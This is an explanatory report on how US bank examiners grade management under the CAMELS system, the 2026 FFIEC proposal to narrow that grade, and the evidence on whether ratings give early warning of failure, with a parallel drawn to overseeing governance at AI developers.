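# Bank management ratings and governance warning signs at AI developers

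## What bank examiners do and why their judgments interest people who oversee AI

A bank examination is an inspection of a single bank by the public authority that supervises it. In the United States, examiners read the bank's loan files and internal reports, question its staff, and grade it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) in six areas. Five are financial, and the other is management, which covers how well the board and executives identify and control risk. US supervisors have graded management since 1979, and a bank can receive a poor management grade while its accounts still look healthy.

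That practice is relevant to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody could tell from a developer's financial accounts that it was becoming worse at managing safety, so much of the public argument relies on evidence about people, such as who resigned, what an employee disclosed, why a board fell out with its chief executive, and which promise a company dropped. Bank supervisors have spent decades turning roughly similar evidence into a formal grade with consequences, and they are now arguing over how much that evidence should count.

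### Supervision and rules

The main agencies that supervise American banks are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. These agencies also write rules, which they publish in advance and which cover every bank of a given type. Supervision deals with one bank at a time, largely in private, and relies on the examiner's judgment.

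A bank's capital is its owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer suffer any. Rules set a minimum, but an examiner can grade a bank's capital 3, or less than satisfactory, even when it is comfortably above that minimum, because it looks too small for the risks the bank runs. The *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), which defines the grades, expressly allows this. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the supervisors, first adopted the system in 1979.

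The standard interval between examinations is 12 months, but smaller banks can qualify for 18. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a law firm's summary. To qualify, a bank must also be well capitalised, have no formal enforcement order outstanding, and hold a rating of 1 or 2 both overall and for management. Examination of the largest banks is nearly continuous. Examiners review one business line or function after another during the year, then combine their conclusions in a report at the end of the cycle, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Between visits, supervisors monitor each bank's financial condition remotely.

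When examiners find a weakness that the bank must correct, they issue a written supervisory finding that states the cause, the possible effect and the action they require. The Federal Reserve usually issues a "matter requiring attention", which carries a deadline, and it has a more urgent version for serious problems. The OCC and the FDIC have recently narrowed the use of such findings. Under a rule in effect from 2 November 2026 (summarised in National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*, 2026), their examiners may issue one only for a breach of banking law, or for imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Less serious weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank has no duty to act on.

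### The six components and the composite rating

The rating system is commonly called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components. Capital adequacy is the size and quality of the bank's cushion against losses. Asset quality mostly depends on whether borrowers will repay. Management covers the board and the executives, as well as things like internal controls, audit and the reliability of the information that reaches the top. Earnings are the profits that replenish the bank's capital. Liquidity is the bank's ability to find cash when depositors or lenders want their money. Sensitivity to market risk, which FFIEC added in 1996, is how much a change in interest rates or other market prices could hurt the bank.

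Examiners grade each component from 1 to 5, then give the whole bank a composite rating on the same scale. FFIEC defined the composite grades in words, without a formula, and supervisors usually respond more strictly to worse grades.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Outlook | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | No cause for concern | Routine |
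| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that the board is able and willing to correct | No material concern | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses, which management may be unable or unwilling to fix in time | Failure unlikely | Closer supervision, generally with an informal enforcement action |
| 4 | Unsafe practices and serious problems that the board is not resolving | Failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement action in most cases |
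| 5 | Critically deficient, and in immediate need of outside help | Failure highly probable | Formal enforcement action and continuous attention |

An informal action is typically a memorandum in which the bank commits itself to repairs. Formal actions include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines.

Examiners do not average the components to get the composite. A bank with five components rated 1 and one rated 4 has an average of 1.5, but it would generally get a composite no better than 3, because FFIEC's definition of a composite 2 generally rules out any component worse than 3. Examiners may also weigh components differently from bank to bank. The market-risk grade might count for more at a lender that trades heavily in securities than at a small-town mortgage lender. Examiners also have a standing instruction to give the management component "special consideration" when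 setting the composite, which FFIEC proposed deleting in May 2026.

These ratings depend heavily on the examiner's judgment. Commenters on the 1996 revision complained that the factors were subjective. FFIEC replied that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated", but that an examiner's experience and knowledge of the bank kept them within reasonable limits. It also declined to include comparisons with similar banks in the definitions, because it feared examiners would rely on the statistics to justify a rating.

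### Who sees the ratings, and what follows from a poor one

CAMELS ratings are confidential. Supervisors share them with the bank's directors and senior managers, who have received the component grades as well as the composite since the 1996 revision, but not with depositors, investors or journalists. The usual defence of this secrecy is that publishing a poor rating, such as a 4, could start a run and cause the bank to fail. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking an examiner's judgment at the time, and they may learn of it only after the bank has collapsed and an official review has released the papers.

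Although the ratings are confidential, a mistaken one can harm a bank and its borrowers. *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* (Alix, 2026) lists enforcement actions, fines and obstacles to mergers among the possible results of a poor rating. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, adds higher deposit insurance premiums and complains that the ratings began as an internal tool but now have binding legal and financial effects. Its opponents would probably agree that they have these effects. A bank's composite and management ratings both help determine whether it legally counts as "well managed", a status that lets it expand in certain ways without asking permission first. The FFIEC's 2026 proposal also cites research in which the researchers tried to account for other differences between banks and found that downgraded banks went on to lend markedly less than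 others.

### Soft signals, hard indicators and lead indicators

A hard indicator is a measured quantity with a stated definition. A bank's capital ratio, for example, is its capital divided by its assets, which are usually weighted for risk. Two competent accountants who apply the definition to the same books should get much the same number.

A soft signal is evidence about an organisation that takes judgment to interpret. For example, if a bank's directors never question its chief executive, they may be afraid of him or have good reason to trust him, and examiners have no formula for telling which.

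A lead indicator is a sign that changes early enough before harm occurs for someone to act. Rapid growth is a common example in banking, because lending can grow faster than the systems meant to control it. GAO found that the total assets of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology firms, grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 banks of similar size. The bank failed in March 2023.

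Growth is a hard indicator that also moves early. Whether a sign is measured is separate from when it moves, though people often talk as though soft signals come early and numbers come late. A soft signal can also come too late to serve as a warning, as when a chief executive resigns after the losses have become public. Soft signals deserve a place in supervision only if some of them both move early and add information that the early numbers lack, and each of those conditions needs evidence.

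### Prompt corrective action and the lateness of capital

Prompt corrective action is a well-known attempt in American law to do without judgment. Congress created it after the bank and thrift failures of the 1980s to address weaknesses in oversight that had added to the deposit insurance system's losses, according to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*. The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. As a bank slips down the categories, its supervisor must impose increasingly severe restrictions. This requirement is meant to stop the supervisor from waiting in the hope that the bank will recover. The supervisor can, for instance, require the bank to dismiss directors, and in the lowest category the authority that chartered the bank can close it.

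Capital, the one number that triggers regulatory intervention, tends to fall late. When a borrower starts to struggle, the bank may carry the loan at close to full value for some time, while some payments still arrive or the two sides renegotiate. Once the bank accepts that it will lose money, the loss comes first out of that year's profit. A bank with $10 million of capital and $2 million of annual profit before loan losses can write off $2 million of loans, pay no dividend, and still report $10 million of capital at the end of the year. The bad lending decisions may be years old by the time the capital ratio drops.

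In a 1991 review of 72 cases, GAO found that capital "typically was a lagging, rather than a leading, indicator". It returned to the subject after the financial crisis in *Bank Regulation* (2011). More than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action had done little better at limiting the fund's losses than those that had not, according to *GAO*, an American Banker news report on the findings. GAO explained that problems with assets, earnings or management usually appear before capital suffers, and that a bank already below the capital standards may be too weak to save.

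Silicon Valley Bank's holding company reported a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, but the California regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost market value as interest rates rose, and its capital ratio excluded most of that loss as long as it kept the bonds. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, whose ratio had been 10 percent. GAO estimated that the two failures would cost $22.5 billion.

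These reviews mostly cover banks that were already in difficulty or later failed. They are good evidence that capital falls late in such a bank's decline, but they don't show how many banks had equally poor management and suffered no harm. Without that figure, the case for acting on poor management alone is incomplete.

A companion section of the same law provides for signs other than capital, through standards for operations, management and pay. But it leaves supervisors wide discretion, and FDIC officials told GAO that they had used it to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018. GAO wants Congress to consider mandatory triggers that are not based on capital. FDIC officials saw some merit in the idea but warned that the factors behind past banking crises might not be relevant to the next one.

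### The parallel with AI developers

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the capital ratio, which is itself a late and imperfect measure. Most of the leading companies publish a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. But each company largely chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the results describe a model more than the company's ability to control it. Some laws use a threshold for training computation to determine which developers they cover, but the amount of computation doesn't show whether a developer is careful or reckless.

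Public oversight of AI developers in late 2026 is partial. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models, largely by agreement with the companies. None of these bodies is known to grade a developer's board and executives on how well they control risk, as bank supervisors do for banks.

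People outside an AI developer rely mostly on soft signals, such as a safety researcher's resignation, a leaked document, a fight on the board, or a promise removed from a policy without announcement. A bank examiner who hears that a risk officer has quit can ask for that officer's last reports and question the remaining staff, but someone who reads about a resignation at an AI developer usually can't do either.

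An overseer needs to know whether a resignation or a broken promise at an AI developer reliably predicts serious trouble. Finding out requires counting the false alarms, where the warning sign appeared and no serious trouble followed, as well as the cases where the sign proved right. A separate question is whether and how an overseer can fairly act on such signs, when the evidence is open to dispute and an unjustified penalty does real damage. Banking also gives reason to worry that overseers may do too little. In 37 of the 72 cases that GAO reviewed in 1991, it judged that regulators should have used stronger measures. At these banks, either the causes of the problems were known and still uncorrected, or the bank had a record of defying earlier orders or regulations.

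## What the management rating measures and the 2026 proposal to narrow it

Examiners assign the management rating under a definition that FFIEC wrote in 1996. In May 2026, FFIEC proposed a narrower definition, under which examiners could generally give a poor management rating only where weak risk management had led to "material financial risk". FFIEC did not define that phrase.

### The 1996 definition

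In 1996 the FFIEC separated the duties of directors from those of executives. Directors can stay out of daily operations, but they must set clear limits on risk and make sure suitable policies exist. Executives turn those limits into working procedures. A small lender with a simple business, whose directors take an active part in running it, can earn a good rating with basic controls, while a large and complex bank needs detailed, formal controls.

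Examiners base the grade on twelve factors, listed in no order of importance, and may add others that seem relevant. The right-hand column shows the FFIEC's 2026 proposal for each factor.

| Factor in the 1996 definition | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and management | Keep |
| Ability to plan for and respond to risks from changing conditions or new activities | Keep |
| Adequate internal policies and controls, and conformance with them | Keep the controls, drop conformance with internal policies |
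| Accurate and timely information for management, and systems for monitoring risk | Keep |
| Adequate audits and internal controls | Keep, and add recordkeeping |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | Keep |
| Responsiveness to auditors and supervisors | Remove |
| Management depth and succession | Remove |
| Domination by one person, or concentration of authority | Keep, but ask for comments |
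| Reasonable pay policies and no self-dealing | Reword as avoiding excessive pay, self-dealing and conflicts of interest |
| Willingness to serve the community's banking needs | Remove |
| The bank's overall performance and risk profile | Remove, because other ratings cover it |

A management grade of 2 means satisfactory performance. The bank may have minor weaknesses, but they are not material to its soundness and the bank is addressing them. A 3 means the leadership's performance needs improvement, or risk management is less than satisfactory for the bank's type of business. The leaders may not be capable enough for a bank of that size or condition, and they may be missing significant risks. A 4 means the examiner has concluded that the leaders are missing or mishandling significant risks, that the bank's exposure is excessive, and that the board must act immediately to keep the bank sound.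 A 5 means the problems now threaten the bank's survival and the bank must replace or strengthen its management or board.

The descriptions of ratings 2, 3 and 4 don't mention profit, losses or capital, so an examiner can give management a 3 at a bank with excellent results. Good results can still count in management's favour, because overall performance is one of the twelve factors.

Examiners give management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating. FFIEC's reason was that a bank's risk depends heavily on whether its leaders can respond to changing conditions and handle new activities. That reason concerns the future, while a bank's accounts mostly reflect decisions its leaders have already made, under conditions that may not last. FFIEC never specified how much extra weight management should get.

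### How examiners reach the grade

FFIEC's definitions don't list which documents to read, so examiners have to decide what evidence bears on each factor. Board minutes show which risk reports reached the directors and whether anyone asked about them. Internal audit reports list the weaknesses the bank's own auditors found, and comparing one year's report with the next shows which ones management fixed. In an interview, the examiner might ask the chief risk officer whether executives have ever overruled her, then check the minutes for any episode she describes.

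Uncorrected supervisory findings probably come closest to an objective indicator in the management rating, because a bank has either met a finding's deadline or missed it. Specialist reviews, such as those of computer systems or compliance with consumer law, generally also affect the rating.

The harder step is interpreting the evidence. Three missed deadlines could mean a careless board or a late software project, so examiners look for a common cause behind separate weaknesses. In August 2022, for instance, they traced problems at Silicon Valley Bank to "ineffective board oversight" and weak risk and audit functions, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren. Examiners then judge how serious the weakness is given the bank's size and complexity, and pick the grade whose description fits best.

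### What FFIEC proposed in May 2026

FFIEC published its proposal on 19 May 2026. Michelle Bowman, who chairs FFIEC and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described it as a shift toward transparency, "quantitative factors" and predictability, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. The agencies had analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that management was the most influential component in the composite, particularly in recent years. FFIEC didn't quantify this influence. Examiners following the 1996 instruction would be expected to produce the same result, so the finding doesn't show that they gave management too much weight.

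The proposal would delete the sentence on special consideration, which FFIEC thinks could lead examiners to undervalue the other components. It would also limit examiners to the listed factors except in exceptional circumstances or when business practices have evolved. In those cases, examiners would have to document why the extra factor was critical.

The most contested change is the threshold for a management grade of 3 or worse. An examiner who wanted to give such a grade for weak risk management would generally have to show that it had resulted in material financial risk to the bank. FFIEC would allow three exceptions:

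- the bank's financial or regulatory reports are unreliable;
- it has failed to safeguard its assets;
- it is in significant noncompliance with law or regulation.

FFIEC would limit the composite rating in a similar way. Weak risk management could not by itself justify a 4 or 5 unless it had caused "observable deterioration" in the bank's finances or material financial risk.

FFIEC also proposes smaller edits that drop two conditions for a grade of 2. In the 1996 text, a management grade of 2 requires that someone is addressing the bank's weaknesses, and a composite grade of 2 requires a board that is able and willing to correct them. Together with the removal of responsiveness as a factor, these edits would make a bank's record of fixing problems count for much less than it does now.

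FFIEC also asked about going further, including whether a less than satisfactory management grade should be rare, and need additional justification, when all the other components are satisfactory. It also asked whether examiners should have to justify any composite rating that a single component is driving.

The FFIEC expects banks to spend less effort on immaterial processes and perhaps lend more. It concedes that managers may neglect practices that no longer affect their rating, and that banks could later suffer losses if they delay fixing problems. It calls these drawbacks modest, but assessed them only qualitatively.

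### One bank under both texts

An imaginary bank has strong profits and plenty of capital, and is rated 1 or 2 on all five financial components. Its internal auditors have reported the same weakness two years in a row, and according to the board minutes, directors received the reports without discussing them. The chief risk officer left ten months ago, and the bank has not identified a successor.

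Under the 1996 text, the examiner can count the empty post against management depth and succession, and the neglected reports against responsiveness. A management rating of 2 is hard to defend because nobody is addressing the weakness. The rating is probably 3, or 4 if the examiner thinks the exposure is excessive. The composite could still be 2, since that grade allows a single component at 3, but the special consideration given to management favors a 3, as does the requirement that the board be willing to correct the bank's weaknesses.

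The proposal would remove both of those factors. The examiner could still criticise the board's oversight and ask whether the audit arrangements are adequate. But the grade would depend mostly on what the auditors had found, and much less on the board having ignored them.

| Subject of the ignored audit reports | Likely management grade, 1996 text | Likely management grade, 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
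| Overdue checks on which staff can enter sensitive computer systems | 3 | 2 |
| Property loans above the board's own limit, equal to half the bank's capital | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4, if the examiner can show material financial risk |
| Serious errors in the reports the bank files with its supervisor | 3 | 3, under the exception for unreliable reporting |

These grades are estimates, and two experienced examiners might well disagree on them. The computer access case shows the change most clearly. The board's conduct is the same in all three cases, but in this one the proposal would probably let the bank keep a satisfactory grade. This matters because a management grade of 3 disqualifies a small bank from the 18-month examination cycle. If FFIEC also decided that poor management grades should be rare at otherwise satisfactory banks, the examiner would need additional justification for a poor grade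 even in the property loan case.

### Subjectivity, weight and double counting

Large banks have wanted something like this for years. The Bank Policy Institute petitioned the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in 2020 to revise the rating system, arguing that the ratings now had consequences their designers had not planned for. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, which presents the institute's current case, objects that a bank can get an unsatisfactory management grade for disobeying examiners, however strong its finances are. Critics of the proposal would reply that this is partly what the grade is for. But the complaint has some merit, because a bank can get a worse grade for rightly resisting an unreasonable demand.

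The industry's best-known figure for arguing that management gets undue weight comes from a separate rating system, which the Federal Reserve uses to rate the parent companies of the largest banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. In the last quarter of 2024, 23 of 36 large institutions fell short of "well managed" status, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Risks Bank Blowups With Ratings Changes, Critics Warn*. Bowman pointed out that many of them had sufficient capital and liquidity. That could mean examiners were too harsh about governance, or equally that many large banks had ample capital but poor controls. Good capital ratios don't distinguish between these explanations, because capital tends to fall late in a bank's decline.

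In July 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to relax the test. A company would no longer lose its well-managed status for a single grade of "deficient-1", the milder of the two failing grades. It would still lose that status for two such grades or for a single "deficient-2". The Federal Reserve has since made the change final. In a joint comment letter, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute urged supervisors to make similar changes to CAMELS as an immediate next step, ABA Banking Journal reported.

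A separate complaint is that the composite rating can count the same weakness twice. If a bank's property loans go bad, examiners might lower its asset quality grade, then lower its management grade as well because they conclude that management failed to control the lending. If they also give management extra weight in the composite, the one weakness lowers the composite through both grades. FFIEC rejected this objection in 1996, reasoning that one problem can properly affect several components.

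Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, supports the new proposal's general direction but thinks it does not go far enough. In a statement published by his agency, the OCC (2026), he said that the management rating had historically repeated deficiencies that other components already captured. He wants the management rating to be a "standalone assessment" and no single component to drive the composite rating disproportionately without extenuating circumstances.

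A supervisor learns nothing from a management grade that only repeats the asset quality grade. The management grade is most informative when it differs from the others, as when a bank with good financial grades gets a poor one for management. FFIEC's threshold would make that combination less common, because if examiners have to wait for material financial risk, the same risk will often have already lowered the grade for assets, liquidity or market risk. The proposal could therefore increase the duplication that Gould wants to remove, and a rule that poor management grades should be rare at otherwise satisfactory banks would increase it further. FFIEC would offset some of this by deleting most of the general language about management's abilities from the five financial components.

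The Bank Policy Institute's own remedy is to abolish the management component, or replace it with one that counts operational risks and internal controls only as far as they may harm the bank's financial condition. Either change would resolve the double counting, but the people who run the bank would no longer get a separate grade.

### Whether a rating that waits for financial risk can still lead

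Clifford Rossi, a former bank risk executive who teaches finance at the University of Maryland, argued against the change soon after FFIEC published it. In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026), he warned that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a related objection from an early comment letter, that examiners would be replacing forward-looking judgment with a lagging indicator.

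Whether they are right depends on what "material financial risk" means. Trouble at a bank often develops in stages: controls weaken, the bank builds up dangerous exposures, losses appear, and capital falls. The 1996 definition lets examiners downgrade management as soon as controls weaken. Under the proposal, examiners would usually have to wait at least until the exposures had built up.

FFIEC seems to think material financial risk can exist before any damage does, because its proposed limit on composite grades of 4 and 5 treats observable deterioration and material financial risk as separate grounds. If so, the management rating would still change before losses appear and well before capital is affected, though later than it can now. But the proposal doesn't define "material financial risk", and an examiner who took it to mean visible damage would act much later.

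How much warning supervisors would lose also depends on the kind of problem. A lender that ignores its own limits on property loans may take years to build up a dangerous amount of them, so an examiner who waits for the exposure still has time to act. But weak computer security doesn't show up in a bank's finances until somebody breaks in, when a downgrade is too late to prevent it. Fraud often gives just as little warning, although the exception for failing to safeguard assets might cover some cases.

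Hickenlooper and Warren argue that by the time a risk is large enough to justify supervisory action, it may be too late, because depositors can now withdraw tens of billions of dollars in a day. Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They note that the banks that failed in 2008 and 2023 were classed as well capitalised shortly before, and infer that the financial measures showed no material risk. But "well capitalised" covers only a bank's capital, not its liquidity or interest-rate exposure. Their main example, Silicon Valley Bank, also fits this inference poorly, because they describe its interest-rate exposure as a material financial risk that supervisors were slow to escalate.

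Many banks with an empty post or a neglected audit report never get into serious trouble, and downgrading them harms them without any benefit. Waiting until a threshold is met would avoid some of these false alarms, which critics tend to overlook. Neither side has counted how many false alarms it would avoid, or how many correct warnings would be lost. The FFIEC does acknowledge research in which ratings under the existing system were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone.

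Supporters can also say that examiners could still issue written criticism of a weakness without lowering a grade. But under the new OCC and FDIC rule, a bank may ignore the less serious criticisms, which count only as observations. And under FFIEC's proposal, responsiveness to supervisors would no longer be a factor in the management grade. A bank could therefore disregard a series of correct observations and still have a satisfactory grade until one of the weaknesses became a financial risk.

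The narrowed rating would probably still change before capital does. But it would give less warning of weaknesses that cause sudden damage, for which the present definition is most useful.

### The comments of August 2026

The FFIEC had received about 80 comments when the deadline passed on 17 August, according to Banking Dive, and commenters overwhelmingly wanted more detail on what material financial risk means. Credit unions, banks and supervisors objected to the legal ambiguity, as Campbell reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). The North Carolina Bankers Association feared that different teams of examiners would apply the phrase differently. California's bank regulator called the missing definition "a glaring omission", given how much depends on the ratings.

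The community bankers' trade association, ICBA (2026), took a position between the large banks and the critics. It supported guardrails against excessive subjectivity, but warned that too much emphasis on material financial risk could shift attention from a failure to its financial consequences. It also did not want the new standard to reduce scrutiny of institutions big enough to threaten financial stability, some of which compete with its members. ICBA proposed the phrase "material safety and soundness concern" instead, which is hardly more precise but would let an examiner act on a managerial weakness before it affected the bank's finances.

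The two senators would keep FFIEC's phrase and add "risks that could develop into material financial risks". This would restore the rating's role as an early warning, but almost any weakness could develop into something worse, so the threshold might exclude very little.

State supervisors disagreed about the proposal. The bank commissioner of Kansas called management the most important factor in CAMELS, and the Illinois regulator said that the proposal ignored a strong causal connection between competent management and a bank's results. CSBS (2026), the national organisation of state bank regulators, was more favourable, saying in a joint letter with two similar bodies that the framework at its core met high standards of fairness and transparency. It welcomed the exception for significant noncompliance with law, but insisted that examiners should identify significant management risks early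 and reflect them clearly in both the management and composite ratings. A strict reading of the threshold would make that difficult.

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association asked for definitions of both material financial risk and "significant non-compliance". A numerical definition looks unlikely. The OCC and FDIC finished their rule on supervisory findings ten days after the comment deadline. They declined to define "material" numerically and told examiners to rely on objective facts and sound reasoning, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial Risks*. They also reserved the option of a lower threshold for riskier banks. If FFIEC takes the same approach, examiners will still use judgment, but to decide whether a risk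 is material rather than whether management is good.

As of late August 2026, the changes were still a proposal and the 1996 definition remained in use. In 1996, FFIEC took five months to finalize its proposal. Any final version will formally be a recommendation, which the supervisory agencies then have to build into their own examinations.

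## How well examiners' judgments predict bank trouble

A supervisor who acts on an examiner's judgment assumes that banks with poor ratings fail more often than banks with good ones, that ratings contain information a careful reader of the bank's public accounts would miss, and that ratings worsen early enough for someone to act. Statistical studies strongly support the first claim and give reasonable support to the second. The third is the most demanding, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

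Most of these studies test the composite rating, and only a few cover the management rating. Because the ratings are confidential, most of the researchers work for a bank supervisor or have a co-author who does, and outsiders can't easily check their results.

### Ratings in the years before a failure

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers about 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 and uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations. Around 550 of the banks failed. Composite ratings averaged 1.8 across all banks, but 4.5 in the last year before a failure.

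| Quarterly observations | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 89% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Banks within five years of failure | 52% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Banks within one year of failure | 7% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

Banks rated 1 or 2 had almost no chance of failing over the next three years. The chance was 6 percent for banks rated 4 and 30 percent for banks rated 5.

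Older research also found that ratings predict failure. Correia and colleagues cite this finding from David Wheelock and Paul Wilson, who studied how long individual banks survived between 1984 and 1993. Their time-to-failure model estimates the chance that a bank fails in the next period, given that it has survived so far, so it can use the history of every bank, including those that never fail. Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago, who discussed the Correia paper at a conference in February 2026, suggested trying such a model there too.

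This correlation partly reflects supervisors' ability to predict their own decisions. An American bank usually fails when a supervisor decides to close it. Correia and colleagues explain in a revised abstract that such decisions typically rest on hard information about book equity, the owners' stake as recorded in the bank's accounts. The supervisors who rate a bank 5 may therefore soon help to close it.

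Tomy also called one-year prediction an easy test. Simple accounting ratios can predict corporate bankruptcy over short periods, and the well-known Altman Z-score does so with 95 percent accuracy a year ahead. Examiners might also wait to give a 5 until outsiders can see that the bank is failing, perhaps to protect their own reputations. If so, the rating's high correlation with failure would be of little practical use, because the distress would already be visible.

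Most of the failures came after the 2008 financial crisis, and the typical failing bank was losing money on loans. The study therefore mainly tests how well ratings predict trouble from loan losses. It can't show that examiners are equally good at spotting fraud or a bad bet on interest rates.

### What ratings add to the public accounts

Researchers can test Tomy's objection by comparing ratings with banks' public accounts. Correia and colleagues built a statistical model from published figures on each bank's profits, its reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive source of funding) and its loan growth over three years, then compared the model's predictions with those from the composite rating.

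Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a bank that is going to fail as riskier than one that is not, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the scores below, the researchers gave each model only the data up to the year of the prediction. All the models also account for the bank's age.

| When the bank fails | Composite rating alone | Public accounts alone | Both together |
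|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Over one year, the rating does slightly better than the accounts, and combining them brings no improvement. But when failures are rare, a model can get a high AUC just by ranking thousands of healthy banks as safe. The researchers therefore also checked how often a warning was correct when each model's threshold was set to flag one in ten of the failures. Of the cases flagged, 28 percent failed within the year using the rating alone, 30 percent using the accounts alone, and 50 percent using both.

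This is probably the best evidence that examiners know something the accounts don't show. If ratings only repeated information in the accounts, adding them should not have improved the warnings so much. But the combined model is also more flexible than the other two, which may explain some of the improvement.

Comparing ratings with accounts also understates what examiners contribute, because examiners help to correct the accounts. If they review a bank's loans and decide that it has overvalued them, the bank has to recognise the loss and file revised figures. A bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity downward after an examination, and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. Revisions after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

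Some of those revisions might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared examinations led by federal and state agencies at banks that alternate between the two. Revisions were more common after federal examinations. Since these banks knew well in advance which agency would lead, the difference suggests that examiners caused at least some of the revisions. An accounting model that predicts failure well under close supervision might do worse if supervisors stopped checking the figures.

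The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, a review of earlier research, describes a general consensus that the private information in ratings helps supervisors monitor banks. It adds that this information appears to affect the prices of bank securities when it reaches investors. That reaction suggests the ratings contain information investors did not already have.

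### How quickly a rating goes stale

Banks publish accounts every quarter, but a bank may keep the same rating for a year or more. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) measured how much this delay matters. They studied the ratings that 9,880 banks held at the end of 1987, when the system had five components and many banks went several years between examinations. Of these banks, 244 failed in the two years from April 1988.

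Cole and Gunther compared examiners' ratings with a model built from seven accounting ratios, covering capital, bad loans, foreclosed property, income, securities and large deposits. They fitted the model to year-end 1985 accounts and the failures that followed, then applied it to year-end 1987 accounts. They ranked the banks from worst to best by the model and again by composite rating, breaking ties in the composite with the average of the component ratings. Then they counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth of each ranking.

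| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by rating | Failures in the worst tenth by accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

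Fresh ratings did about as well as the accounts or slightly better. The ratings did worse than the accounts once the sample included any that were three quarters old, and the gap was very large among banks with ratings from 1986 or earlier. Cole and Gunther got similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992. They didn't recommend replacing examinations with the model, partly because the model depends on accurate accounts, and periodic examinations are needed to keep accounts accurate.

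Ratings today are probably more up to date for banks already in difficulty. From 2000 to 2023, the average gap between examinations was 415 days for all banks, but 177 days for banks in their last year before failure. A bank that nobody yet suspects stays on the ordinary schedule of an examination every 12 or 18 months, so its rating is more likely to be out of date, even though early warning would be most useful there.

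### Whether the warning comes early enough

The age of ratings doesn't fully explain why they give little early warning. When Correia and colleagues compared ratings with accounts only on examination dates, when every rating was new, the gap in how well the two predicted trouble hardly changed. Even a new rating predicts trouble over the next year much better than over the next five.

Recent loan growth alone predicted failures four to five years away better than the composite rating did (AUC of 0.738 versus 0.656). Banks whose loans had grown fastest over the past three years were the most likely to fail within the next five, but examiners gave them only slightly worse ratings than other banks. The share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low from 2000 to 2007, while credit was expanding rapidly.

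The researchers offer two explanations. Examiners may neglect the risks during a boom, as investors do. Or they may see the risks but hesitate to restrict a profitable bank, because a mistake would do economic and political harm. The data don't show which explanation is right, and that matters for choosing a remedy. Better training might help examiners who miss the risks, but those who are reluctant to act need support from the agency.

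Ratings contain some early information, but the gains from adding them to the public accounts are small. The AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.858 for failures two to three years away, and from 0.778 to 0.790 for failures four to five years away. A supervisor who could use only one source to predict which banks would be in trouble in five years would do better with the public accounts.

### How much depends on the examiner

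Sumit Agarwal and other economists found in 2014 that federal examiners systematically rated the same banks more harshly than state examiners did. In a later paper, Agarwal put the average gap at 0.07 of a grade after allowing for differences in the banks' accounts, and suggested that state agencies have more incentive to be lenient. State regulators may, for instance, worry more about local lending and jobs.

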